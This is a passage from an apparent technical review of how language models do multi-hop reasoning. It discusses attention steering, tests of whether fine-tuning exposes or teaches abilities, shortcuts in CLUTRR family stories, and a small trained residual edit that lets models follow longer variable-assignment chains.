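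A simpler remedy is to steer the model towards the question and its current plan as it reasons. In *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2025) had models write a short plan before each step, and steered them more strongly when they were less confident. Steering improved Llama 3.1 8B by 2.4 to 5.8 points across six benchmarks, and Phi-4-mini by 0.1 to 10.6, compared with the same plans without steering.

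These results are weaker evidence about attention than the word "steering" suggests. The main version adjusts the model's output probabilities to emphasise the chosen text, without changing any attention weights. A version that reweighted attention heads also beat ordinary written reasoning, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of steering from the effect of the plans. A reminder can also help a model that was already attending to the question.

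Zhang and colleagues examined 300 answers that were still wrong with steering. They attributed 42% to faulty reasoning, 30% to misunderstanding the problem and 21.5% to miscalculation. Steering did slightly worse than ordinary written reasoning on answers of five steps or fewer, which is consistent with models losing sight of the question mainly in longer answers.

### Before the error or after it

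Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, propose that the outputs of certain heads drift in characteristic directions when reasoning goes wrong. They sampled several solutions to each mathematics problem from Llama 3.1 8B and kept the problems with both right and wrong ones. For each head, they averaged its output over all the tokens of the right solutions and over all the tokens of the wrong ones, then took the difference. The main directions of these differences across problems form the head's *error subspace*. The score of a token is

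$$d_t = \| B(a_t - \mu) \|^2$$

where $a_t$ is the head's output, $\mu$ is its average over correct solutions and the rows of $B$ are the error directions.

The researchers use a low standard when they describe right and wrong solutions as highly separable. They highlight heads with an *AUROC* above 0.65, which means that a randomly chosen wrong solution scores higher than a randomly chosen right one more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In this test, each solution's score was the highest score of any of its tokens, so longer solutions had more chances to score highly. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, their length alone would separate them to some degree.

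The design can't show when the drift begins, because Li and colleagues labelled each solution by its final answer and averaged over its full length. If a 40-step solution goes wrong at step 12, 70% of its steps come after the error. In those steps the model is working with wrong numbers and perhaps trying to check them, so its heads should produce different outputs whatever caused the mistake.

Xu and colleagues' maps have the same limitation, since they also cover whole answers. Deep Decay is especially hard to interpret as a cause because it mainly concerns the summary, and the reasoning may already have failed before the model writes it. Ignoring the steps of a first approach is also appropriate when the model has abandoned that approach.

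Two solutions sampled from the same prompt have identical internal states until the first token at which they differ. A warning sign of failure therefore has to appear after the wording diverges but while both solutions are still correct. To test for such a sign, researchers could cut each failed solution just before its first wrong step, cut correct solutions at the same step for comparison, and check whether the remaining scores still predict failure.

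Li and colleagues also tried steering the model away from errors. When a token's score passes a threshold, their method removes the part of the head's output that lies in the error subspace. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 47.8% to 53.0%. That was the best result from the six settings they tried on that benchmark, and the worst was 49.2%. Across two models and four benchmarks, the 95% confidence intervals with and without steering overlap in every case. A paired comparison on the same problems would be more likely to detect a difference.

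The missing control is to remove a random subspace of the same dimension from the same heads at the same tokens. If accuracy improved only when the error directions were removed, that would be good evidence that they affect the model's reasoning. It still wouldn't show whether removing them prevents errors or helps the model recover from errors it has already made.

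## Using fine-tuning to test reasoning depth

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not its number of layers, whereas steering and ablation change its computation while it runs. If a model fails five-hop questions and then, after some training, answers them in a single pass by following the chain, it already had enough layers before the training. However, it is hard to show that the model follows the chain.

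Fine-tuning may have added a new computation, such as a second lookup. It may have exposed a computation that the model could already perform but didn't use in its answers. Or it may have taught a shortcut that happens to give the right answer on the test questions.

Curth and colleagues found that the output of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning understated its ability. On ten-hop family stories, the logit lens ranked the right answer first in up to 50% of cases at intermediate layers but in only 10% at the last layer, often because the model produced a blank to fill in instead of a family word. Training that only stopped it from writing blanks might therefore have greatly raised its accuracy without adding any reasoning.

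Accuracy and loss curves don't cleanly separate exposing an ability from teaching one, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They propose measuring how much useful information the model absorbs from the training answers:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on training answer $i$ just before it trains on that answer, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss on new questions. If four answers have losses of 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits and $L_{\text{test}}$ is 0.5 bits, the excess description length (EDL) is 7 − 4 × 0.5 = 5 bits.

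Fine-tuning should take few bits of information to expose an existing ability and many more to teach a new one. *Bits That Count* reports that the totals differ by orders of magnitude. Each further example should add less information when the ability already exists, but the amount per example may rise at first when the ability is new. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

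But this measure can't rule out a shortcut. Donoway and colleagues stress that it records better predictions regardless of the mechanism that produces them, and a model may need very little information to learn a simple shortcut.

### What a good test needs

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) includes most of the necessary controls. The program generates short stories about families by building a random family tree, picking two relatives, and selecting a chain of facts that implies how they are related. The story states those facts, and the model has to work out the relation.

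Names should be new or random, so that the model can't memorise individuals. Some combinations of relations should appear only in the test. Training should still cover every pair of relations that can occur together, because the model needs to learn what each pair means. Test chains should also be longer than any in training. In the original experiments, the models were trained on chains of up to three or four hops and tested on chains of up to ten. All of them, including a graph network that received the relations directly instead of as text, became less accurate as the chains grew.

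The test also needs distractors, because without them a model can use every relation in the story instead of selecting the relevant ones. But one early text model improved from 58% to 76% when the stories included extra facts it didn't need. Sinha and colleagues suspect that these facts revealed people's genders.

A single training run can overstate or understate how well a model usually learns a task. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers hundreds of times to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that did well on the longer numbers and a group that did badly. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports large differences among five runs on identical data. Accuracy on longer inputs also fluctuated during training, so the result could depend on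 when the researchers stopped.

Another control is to train on single steps alone. If this improved performance on long chains, the model could probably already combine steps and only needed to perform each one better. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, on tasks such as inserting and deleting items in a list, using models that could write out their reasoning. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on mixed sequences, while training on sequences improved performance on both.

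He et al. found that models given ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions did well at the lengths they were trained on but much worse on larger problems. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, held up better. A model may therefore fail on longer chains because of how it was trained, not because it has too few layers.

Finally, researchers should check that the model can still predict ordinary text, and measure its internal states before and after training. The three explanations predict different results:

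| Measurement | Ability exposed | Computation added | Shortcut learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate answers before training | Present | Absent | Present or absent |
| Information needed from training | Little | Much more | Often little |
| Accuracy on longer chains | Good, within the original circuit's reach | Good, if the new circuit is general | Good, wherever the shortcut works |
| Accuracy where the shortcut gives a wrong answer | Good | Good | Poor |
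| Effect of patching an intermediate answer after training | Changes the final answer, through the original heads | Changes the final answer, through new heads or routes | Little or none |

Real cases can be mixed. Training might strengthen some existing heads, recruit others and teach a shortcut for the easiest questions.

### High accuracy without the right method

High accuracy at trained lengths can be weak evidence of reasoning. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether a statement follows from given facts and rules in up to six steps. They generated problems in two ways. In one, they chose the rules at random and then worked out which statements followed. In the other, they first decided which statements were true and then chose rules to fit. Either method could produce any problem in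 the full set.

BERT models trained on the first kind of problem got 95.5% of new six-step problems of that kind right, but only 57.3% of the second kind, not far above guessing. The architecture was deep enough to solve every problem, because the researchers had worked out by hand a set of weights that did so. They concluded that BERT had learned to use statistical clues, such as the fact that a statement is more likely to follow when a problem contains more rules.

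*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows how to detect a specific shortcut. The researchers trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of up to five additions and subtractions, such as $a = 6 + 2$, $b = a - 3$, $c = 4 + b$. When the equations always came in order, the model scored 100% at trained lengths, 99% at six steps and nearly 90% at seven. Patching showed that it computed each result from the previous one.

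When the equations came in random order, the model instead learned to combine the numbers directly. In this example, that gives $6 + 2 - 3 + 4 = 9$, which is correct, but the method fails if the second equation is $b = 3 - a$. On five-step problems with the equations presented in order, this model's accuracy was 92% when no variable was subtracted and 3% when four were. Testing only on problems without subtracted variables would not have revealed this failure.

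Even the model that worked step by step had learned something narrower than general reasoning. Each equation used the result immediately before it, so the model never had to find a variable by name.

Better accuracy on longer test chains is not sufficient evidence either. *Thinking with Knowledge Graphs* (Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis, 2024) used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B on one- and two-hop facts, and the model's accuracy on three-hop questions rose from 20.4% to as much as 38.0%. But 97% of those questions began with a pair of relations that also appeared in training, and the study included no internal measurements, so any of the three explanations could account for the gain.

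### Curth and colleagues' family stories

Curth and colleagues' study comes closer to the full design. They used CLUTRR's simplest stories, without distractors, and ended each with an unfinished sentence. A two-hop story might say that Emma's father is Luke and Luke's brother is Paul, then end "Therefore, Paul is Emma's", which the model should complete with "uncle". All 14 possible answers were single tokens, so the model had to find the answer in one pass.

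The researchers applied the logit lens to the final position after every layer. They recorded the total probability of the 14 family words, whether the right answer ranked first among all tokens, and whether it ranked first among the family words. The last measure can detect a right answer even when a token outside the family words, such as a blank, is more probable.

They combined this with the patching method described earlier, which restores one changed relation at a single layer and position. If restoring it has little effect at either the changed word or the final position, the information has probably spread to the tokens between them. The number of layers where this happens gives an estimate of how much depth the model uses to combine information across the story.

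They first tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters. Family words became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In several larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-reasoning, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on short stories than on long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference.

The delay in accuracy is partly expected, because a curve that never rises far also seems to start late. But the total probability of family words also rose later for long stories, and that measure doesn't depend on the model being right. This is modest evidence that the larger models use more layers for harder stories.

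### LoRA against full fine-tuning

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models are small and old by current standards. The main training set had 1,000 stories of two to ten hops, and the models went through it 20 times. Only the final answer counted towards the loss. The people in the stories had names such as Person1 and Person2, numbered in random order. The test stories used combinations of relations that were not in the training set.

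One version of each model used LoRA on the attention matrices alone, and the other trained all the weights. For GPT-2 Large, LoRA trains about 2.9 million parameters, or 0.4% of the model's size. That is small for fine-tuning but far more than the 10 to 100 parameters that can be enough to expose an ability, so using LoRA doesn't by itself show that the model already had the ability.

| | LoRA on attention | Full fine-tuning |
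|---|---|---|
| New stories of trained length | Learned | Learned |
| Stories of 11–15 hops | No loss of accuracy | Accuracy fell |
| Ability to predict ordinary text | Mostly kept | Lost |
| Layer where family words become readable | About the same as before | Much earlier |
| Right answers appear later for longer stories | No | Yes, especially in larger models |
| Layers spent combining information across tokens | About the same range as before | Many more |

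Fine-tuning could severely damage a model's language ability. The researchers measured this using *perplexity* on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. For the largest GPT-2, it rose from 14.2 to 14.5 with LoRA and to over 1,000 with full fine-tuning. But LoRA raised it from 14.6 to 137 in the 410-million-parameter Pythia and to over 1,000 in the smallest Pythia. Curth and colleagues suggest that this happened because they trained an additional attention matrix in the Pythia models.

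Patching showed that both kinds of training changed how the models processed the stories, so LoRA did more than teach its models to answer with a family word. The fine-tuned models began combining relations as they read, before the last sentence revealed which two people mattered. The fully fine-tuned models did this across all layers. The LoRA models still used the earliest layers to assemble tokens into meaningful words, but they brought the first relation into the final position much later than before training.

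### Did full fine-tuning use up the depth?

The fully fine-tuned models most clearly used extra layers for harder stories, yet they did worse on the longest ones. Curth and colleagues suggest that the two results are connected. If a model learns to use all its layers on ten-hop stories, it has none left for an eleventh hop. LoRA is constrained by the model's existing layout, so it may leave some layers free.

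The problem would have to be the method full fine-tuning taught the models, which used whatever depth was available, rather than an absolute shortage of layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and the smallest has 12, and both trained on the same lengths.

In the fully fine-tuned models, the first relation in a story was the last to reach the final position. If these models ran out of layers on an 11-hop story, they should leave out that relation, so changing it should often have no effect on the answer. Curth and colleagues did not report testing this prediction.

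Another, simpler explanation is that the learning rate was too high for full fine-tuning. Both kinds of training used a rate of 0.0002, which is common for LoRA, but Zhao and colleagues used a rate 20 times lower when training all the weights of small Qwen2.5 models. Changing the weights too aggressively could have destroyed both the language ability and any solution that worked at greater lengths. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate would test this. The two versions also differed in which matrices they trained, so a third version that trained only the full attention matrices would help to identify the cause.

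The study reports no repeat runs with different seeds. But the contrast appeared across models of several sizes from two families, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

### Shortcuts in a three-generation family

The LoRA models' success on long stories is also open to question. CLUTRR's families have only three generations, so a 15-hop chain has to go up and down repeatedly or pass through many siblings. Curth and colleagues had to allow larger families to generate such stories, and they warn that the stories may permit shortcuts. Adding a sibling to a chain usually leaves the answer unchanged, so a model that largely ignored siblings would have far fewer steps to work through.

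Counting generations would work well too. Score each step to a parent as +1, each step to a child as −1, and each step to a sibling or spouse as 0, then take the gender from the last relation. If the last person is male, the total leaves very few answers:

| Total | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| +2 | Grandfather |
| +1 | Father or uncle |
| 0 | Brother |
| −1 | Son or nephew |
| −2 | Grandson |

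This method works at any length and ignores the order of the relations. It would also suit a transformer, because a head that attends equally to all the relation words averages their values, which is close to keeping a tally.

Pairs of stories that differ only in the order of their relations would reveal the shortcut. Emma's brother's father is her father, but her father's brother is her uncle. Both chains contain the same two relations, total +1 and end with a man, so a model that only counts would give the same answer for each. Researchers could build longer chains around such pairs, much as Lin and colleagues used subtracted variables.

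The model may not need the names either. In the examples that Curth and colleagues print, the sentences follow the chain in order, so a model could combine the relation words from left to right without checking that the Luke in one sentence is the Luke in the next. Random names prevent memorisation but don't force the model to match names across sentences. Shuffling the sentences would force it to, as would adding a distractor family, which Guo and colleagues did when they fine-tuned Llama 2.

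The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so it can't process 15 relations at one per layer. If it handled the longest stories as well as Curth and colleagues report for LoRA models in general, it must have combined neighbouring relations in parallel, as in the doubling method, or used a shortcut. The LoRA results show that training on stories of up to ten hops can produce a method that works on longer ones, but that method may not follow every hop.

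### An earlier case of strengthening a circuit

Moving internal states between the original model and the fine-tuned one can show more directly what training changed. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes, and the model had to say what one of them contained. Llama 7B got 66% right, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic rather than box questions, one with LoRA and one without, each got 82%.

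In the original model, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads that locate the right object by its position in the list and then fetch its name. The circuit still scored 66% when they replaced every other head's output with its average. The same 72 heads scored 73% and 72% in the two arithmetic models, while random sets of heads scored about 1%.

Prakash and colleagues describe this as recovering at least 88% of the fine-tuned models' performance. That makes the original circuit's contribution to the improvement look larger than it was, because the original model's 66% is already 80% of the 82% reached after fine-tuning. The original heads account for only six or seven of the 16 points gained on their own. When the researchers ran a new search on the arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained most of the original ones. The additional heads did the same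 kinds of work.

They then copied head outputs from the arithmetic models into the original Llama as it processed the same prompt, a method they call *cross-model activation patching*. Copying the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Because this could work only if the models still represented objects in compatible ways, it is good evidence that fine-tuning had built on the existing mechanism. The result doesn't show that those particular heads had improved, because their output also reflects any improvement in earlier heads.

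The study covers one task and three fine-tuned models, as the researchers acknowledge. The task also needs only one lookup, and Llama could already do it fairly well. A model that performs near chance on ten-hop stories may have no complete circuit for fine-tuning to strengthen.

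## A small trained edit that lengthens the chains a model can follow

Fine-tuning can strengthen a circuit only if the model already has one. Jin and colleagues argue that ordinary pretrained models have the parts needed to follow long chains in the prompt, but stop using them after a few steps. Their main evidence is that a small edit at a single layer lets an otherwise unchanged model follow chains of 24 lines or more. The edit acts on each token separately, so it can't follow a chain itself.

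Their programs assign words to variables, then variables to other variables. This one has two chains of three lines each:

```
K = apple
T = river
M = T
B = K
D = B
R = M
print(D)
```

The right answer is "apple", because D leads to B, B to K, and K to the word. Each line takes one lookup, so a 24-line chain is a 24-hop problem. The names and words are random, and the model must answer in one pass. The program above is in *level order*, which lists the first line of every chain, then the second line of every chain, and so on. An *interleaved* program merges the chains at random but keeps each variable's definition before its use.

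*Choice accuracy* scores an answer by comparing only the words at the start of the chains, so guessing gives 50% with two chains and 33% with three. *Exact accuracy* requires the right word to rank first in the model's whole vocabulary.

### Where unedited models stop

The researchers tested thirteen base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on programs with three chains. Measured by choice accuracy, the models' reach ranged from 1.4 to 3.6 lines, with a median of 2.2. Qwen3-8B scored 83.5% at three lines, 54% at four and 41.5% at five. More layers didn't necessarily help, since the 64-layer OLMo-3-32B and the 32-layer OLMo-3-7B both reached about 2.6 lines. Even DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 292 billion parameters, reached only 4.0 lines. Long prompts can't explain such early failures, because Allen-Zhu's birth-year questions, which most models answered no better than chance, were only about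 100 tokens long.

To trace the computation in Qwen3-8B, Jin and colleagues redirected one line to the other chain, or changed the word at the start of a chain, and then patched in states from the original program. The final position took in the nearest link first and had mostly finished with the links by layer 24 of 36. It copied the word at around layer 32, whether the chain had one line or four. On two-line chains, blocking its attention to the links during the earlier stage lowered accuracy from 99% to 76%, but blocking it between the two stages lowered accuracy only to 98%. The model therefore stops following the chain several layers before it copies the word.

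The model also works out part of the chain at the program's own lines. Probes could identify the third line's chain from layer 9 and the fourth line's from layer 17, but not the chain of any later line. In the other models, progress stopped at the third, fourth or fifth line. The model can then follow one or two more links at the final position. For example, if the question is about line 5 and the model has already encoded line 4's chain at that line, one lookup is enough.

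The patching results also support this. In models with 16 to 64 layers, the influence of a link left its own line over about seven layers. Deeper models apparently don't use their extra layers to follow more links.

### What the edit does

The edit changes the residual stream as it enters one layer:

$$h \leftarrow sh + BAh$$

Here $h$ is the state at one token, which in Qwen3-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The matrix $A$ ($8 \times 4096$) reduces the state to eight numbers, and the matrix $B$ ($4096 \times 8$) turns those into a vector that is added to the stream. The number $s$ rescales the original state. Training adjusts only $A$, $B$ and $s$, which have $2 \times 8 \times 4096 + 1 = 65{,}537$ entries in total, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters.

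LoRA usually replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a scaling factor (Schulman, 2025, *LoRA Without Regret*). Jin and colleagues instead leave every weight matrix unchanged and apply the same kind of small update directly to the state.

If $A$ had one row and $B$ one column, the edit would measure how far the state points in one direction and add a proportional amount in another. If an early layer wrote a variable's name in a direction that later attention heads did not use, the edit could copy the name into a direction they used. This is only an illustration, because the researchers have not worked out what the eight directions encode.

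Training the edit at layer 14 of Qwen3-8B took 1,200 steps, each with 16 two-chain programs of up to 20 lines. The loss also penalised any change in the model's predictions on Wikipedia text, where perplexity rose only from 10.14 to 10.15. On 24-line chains, longer than any in training, exact accuracy rose from 15.5% to 99%. Two further training runs gave about 95%. Another edit, trained on chains of up to 40 lines, let the model follow chains of up to 50 lines.

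Part of the rise to 99% comes from the model learning the answer format. The unedited model scored 15.5%, far below the 50% it would get by picking one of the two starting words at random, so it often answered with something else. An edit at layer 26 taught the model to give one of the two words, but not how to choose the right one. In a separate comparison on 24-line chains, exact accuracy was 17.5% without an edit, 54.5% with the edit at layer 26 and 96.5% with it at layer 14. Format can explain roughly 37 points of the 79-point gain at layer 14, and the other 42 come from following the chain.

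Most other models also improved. With the best edit, eight of the eleven edited models reached at least 24 lines, the longest length in that test. The three smallest models fell short, and Llama 3.2 1B reached only six lines.

The edit is less reliable on arrangements that it did not see in training. These are Qwen3-8B's exact accuracies:

| Program | Unedited, 16 lines | Edited, 8 lines | Edited, 16 lines | Edited, 24 lines |
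|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chains, level order | 15.5% | 100% | 98.5% | 99% |
| Two chains, interleaved | 21.5% | 95% | 82% | 76.5% |
| Three chains, level order | 8% | 83.5% | 58% | Not tested |

One likely reason for the drop on interleaved programs is that, when two chains are in level order, the line a model needs next is always within three lines of the current one. The edited model may have come to rely on this.

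### A relay through the middle layers

With the edit, information about which chain is which travels much further down the program. Jin and colleagues call this the *relay*. On 16-line chains, the probes could read the identity of every line by layer 22. The table compares this progress with how far up its own chain a line attended, counting a distance only if the line's own chain received at least 10 percentage points more attention than the other chain:

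| Layer | Last readable line | Lines up the chain that a line attends to |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 2 |
| 17 | 6 | 2 |
| 18 | 6 | 2 |
| 19 | 8 | 3 |
| 20 | 9 | 4 |
| 21 | 13 | 6 |
| 22 | 16 | 7 |

Suppose lines 1 to 9 already carry their chain's identity and line 13 does not. If line 13 attends four lines up, it can copy the identity from line 9. Line 14 would have to attend five lines up to do the same. A layer should therefore advance the relay by no more lines than its heads reach, and no layer in the table exceeds that limit.

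To attend four lines up its own chain, a line needs information that identifies that earlier line, which it seems to get from its parent line. In the example program, "D = B" contains the name B, and its parent, "B = K", contains K. After attending to its parent, the line for D carries the name K too, and can attend directly to "K = apple". The names of variables three to seven lines up became readable by probes at successively later layers. Probe accuracy fell from 41% for the nearest of these names to 14% for the furthest, compared with 3% by chance, so the lines encoded the distant names only weakly.

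The relay covers several lines per layer, faster than one hop per layer, but it doesn't follow the doubling method. Attention distances grew by one or two lines at a time, and a head often spread its attention over several earlier lines instead of jumping to one.

### Cutting the relay

The relay would be of little interest if the model did not need it. To test this, Jin and colleagues blocked each line's attention to its parent in layers 14 to 22. Choice accuracy fell to chance:

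| Blocked attention | 6 lines | 8 lines | 12 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the parent line, layers 14–22 | 53% | 48% | 55% |
| To the matching line of the other chain, layers 14–22 | 99% | 93% | 90% |
| To the parent line, layers 23–29 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The last row is useful because it makes the same cut in later layers, after the relay has finished and lines no longer need their parents. Patching showed the same order of events. When the researchers redirected the second line of a chain, restoring the original state repaired the answer at progressively later lines, and finally at the position that produces the answer.

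They also removed heads, using interleaved 16-line programs on which the edited model scored about 90%. Accuracy fell to 53% without ten heads that attend to parent lines, and to 83% without ten random heads from the same layers. It fell to 65% without eight heads that attend further up the chain, but was 90% without the matching random set. A single random set is a weak control, as Kadir and Sonntag's experiments showed. The researchers used a stronger control with Ouro-1.4B, a *looped model*, which runs its layers several times before answering. Removing its seven furthest-reading heads cut its reach to 12 lines after four loops. When they instead removed random sets of seven heads, the lowest reach across twenty sets was 22 lines.

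With only two chains, a model could work out a line's chain by elimination, because a line that isn't in one must be in the other. On programs with three chains, stopping Ouro's lines from attending beyond their parents on their own chain cut its reach after three loops from 12.7 to 7.6 lines. Blocking attention to the other two chains left its reach at 12.4. Elimination therefore doesn't explain the result, at least when there are three chains.

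The Ouro experiments also show that the method of blocking attention can change the conclusion. With distant lines masked before the softmax, hiding only a line's own chain shortened the reach more (to 8.4 lines) than hiding both chains did (to 10.6), because the softmax moved the missing attention to the other chain. Blocking attention to parent lines stopped the relay both with masking before the softmax and with zeroing the weights afterwards.

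### How much was there before the edit

The edit can't pass information between tokens, so the frozen layers must do all the lookups. Training and applying it only on the program's tokens worked as well as applying it everywhere, while applying it only at the question added only two to four lines to the chains the model could follow. The edit evidently changes the information later heads can get from the program's lines, not how the model reads the finished result.

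An even simpler change, adding one fixed vector to every token in Ouro, raised its reach from 2.5 lines to 7.1 after four loops. The vector is the same for every program, so it contains no information about which variable leads where. The model must already have been able to follow about seven lines, and the vector only triggered that ability.

Jin and colleagues trained the same kind of edit on each of the earlier versions of OLMo-3-7B and found that this ability develops during pretraining. After 21 billion tokens of pretraining, the edited model could look up a single line 99% of the time but scored only 58.5% on two-line chains. With an edit, the model's reach was 10.2 lines after 84 billion tokens and 23.7 lines after 336 billion. Without an edit, its reach stayed below two lines throughout, so ordinary accuracy tests would have missed nearly all of this development.

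Even so, the edit does more than activate a finished circuit. Before the edit, the heads in Ouro that later read far up the chain mostly read no further than the parent line. Training gave these existing heads a new use, so the edit partly exposes an ability and partly adds one. The study did not measure how much information the edit had to learn.

### Where the edit has to go

Moving the edit by a single layer can sharply reduce its reach. At layer 20 of Qwen3-8B it gave a reach of 20.5 lines, and at layer 21 only 5.2. A second pair of training runs gave 21.8 and 6.5. OLMo-3-7B showed a similar drop between layers 12 and 15, and Llama 3.1 8B between layers 13 and 15. Qwen3-8B still has 15 layers to run when the edit acts at layer 21, so the drop isn't simply due to a shortage of layers. Those layers can continue a relay already under way, but the edit can't start one there.

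The type of edit mattered less than the layer it was applied to. Rank-8 LoRA on the weight matrices of layer 14 scored 90% on 24-line chains, and a method that moves the state in several small steps scored 94%. At layer 26, both methods were close to chance at choosing between the chains.

Jin and colleagues then tried to predict the last useful layer without training any edits. Their *cutoff* is the layer in the unedited model by which half of a link's influence has left its own line, measured by patching three-line programs. They used five models to settle on this measure and two simpler rules. They registered predictions for four more models nine minutes before saving the first of their results. A prediction would count as correct if it fell within the observed range or one layer outside it, and they required at least three of the four to be correct.

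| Model | Total layers | Last useful layer lies between | Cutoff | 45% of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 7 and 8 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 20 and 22 | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 24 and 27 | 23.0 | 21.6 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 64 | 22 and 26 | 19.0 | 28.8 |

The cutoff passed, missing only OLMo-3-32B. Its average error on the four models was 2.25 layers, compared with 3.45 for the rule of 45% of depth. Over all nine models, however, its average error was 2.22 layers, compared with 2.27 for a rule of 48% of depth. The researchers chose 48% after seeing the results, which makes that rule look better than it is. Even so, nine models are too few to show that the cutoff is better, and the cutoff takes far more work to calculate. Anyone using this method would still have to try several layers.

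### Models that run their layers more than once

Repeating the middle layers might seem enough to continue the relay, but by itself it adds little. Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers and normally runs them four times. With an edit at layer 6 in every loop, extra loops became much more useful:

| Loops | Reach, unedited | Edit trained on up to 20 lines | Edit trained on up to 40 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
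| 3 | 2.3 | 17.0 | 24.6 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 26.7 | 60.0 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 37.4 | 145.5 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 40.9 | At least 160 |

With the longer-trained edit and eight loops, Ouro scored 87% on 160-line chains, four times the longest in training. At twelve loops, the longest chain it could follow fell to about 20 lines. Another looped model, Huginn, could follow 58 lines after 16 repetitions of its core layers but only 13 after 64. A second run of Ouro's longer training gave 52 lines after four loops instead of 60, so the exact figures depend partly on the training run.

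The relay advanced almost entirely in layers 7 to 15 of each loop. An edit applied only in the first loop still gave a reach of 21.5 lines after three loops and about 25 after four, so the later loops kept extending the reach without an edit. An edit applied only in the last of four loops gave a reach of 21.6 lines at layer 6 but 2.6 at layer 20, hardly better than no edit. The edit at layer 20 did help when it was applied in every loop, because each loop after the first provided another pass through the middle layers.

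Standard models can also benefit from repeating layers. Running layers 14 to 22 of Qwen3-8B two more times, with an edit trained for the purpose, raised accuracy on 64-line chains from 34% to 92%.

In Ouro and Huginn, extra loops did little to help the models follow long chains until the researchers added the edit. This complicates Subramani's suggestion that looping explains GPT-6 Astra's success at multi-hop questions, though the comparison is indirect because Astra had to recall facts from its weights.

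### From programs to questions in English

Jin and colleagues replaced the assignments with facts about fictional people, places and works, and trained a new edit on questions of two to five hops. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 97.4%. On six-hop questions, which were not in the training data, it rose from 23% to 88%. The facts were still generated by a program and came with distractor chains, so the new task remains close to the original.

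MuSiQue is a harder test. The researchers trained separate edits on it and gave the models only the paragraphs they needed. The table shows the change in the share of 900 questions answered exactly right, in percentage points:

| Model | Unedited score | Edit at earliest layer tested | Edit at latest layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9% | +11.4 | −1.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 54.4% | +9.4 | −3.3 |
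| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.8% | +17.9 | +2.0 |

Early edits work better here too. The same training on single-hop questions lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 2.3 points, so the gain probably doesn't come only from learning to give short answers.

The evidence that the gain comes from a longer relay is much weaker for MuSiQue. Its questions have two to four hops, and an unedited Qwen3-8B can already follow about three lines of a program. At layer 14, one fixed vector added 7.8 points, almost as much as the full edit's 9.3. In Llama, an edit at layer 16 still added 10.1 points, although edits to that model had stopped working on programs by layer 15. The researchers did not repeat the attention cuts or head removals on MuSiQue, and they present the results as evidence about where to place an edit, not about the mechanism.

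The edits are also specialised, although one trained on short three-chain programs transferred to sentences such as "B means the same as A", raising accuracy on five-line chains from 0% to 94%. The researchers did not try a program-trained edit on MuSiQue, and an edit trained on a base model sometimes lost much of its effect in later versions whose weights had changed more. Perplexity on Wikipedia text is a narrow check for side effects. None of the tests involved chains of facts stored in the weights, where there are no program lines to carry a relay.

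*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026), another study of Ouro, gives a reason to doubt that a mechanism found in synthetic prompts will carry over to natural ones. It tested Ouro on questions such as "What color is in Bob's box?", where the prompt says which box Bob has and what each box contains. Ouro often answered these wrong after one loop and right after three. Mu and Wang took the attention queries at the final position in the third loop and inserted them into the first. This corrected 90% of such errors in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 97% in the 2.6-billion-parameter one. Queries taken from a different question corrected 24% and 21%.

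On natural two-hop questions from MuSiQue and a similar dataset, the same change corrected 34% of the larger model's errors, compared with 19% for queries from another question. In the smaller model the figures were 7% and 6%, even though extra loops had raised its accuracy on those questions from 78% to 93%. The queries that had worked well on the boxes did not reproduce this improvement. Mu and Wang did not test the edit, but the equivalent check would be to block attention between the linked paragraphs in the middle layers of an edited model and see whether its gain on MuSiQue disappears.

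## Training models to combine newly learned facts

The programs in Jin and colleagues' experiments state every fact in the prompt. Combining new facts is much harder for a model when it learned them through fine-tuning and has to recall them from its weights. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested this with fictional people, so that the models could not have seen the answers before. For example, Russ's spouse is Hay, Hay was born in the city of Showing, and the two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

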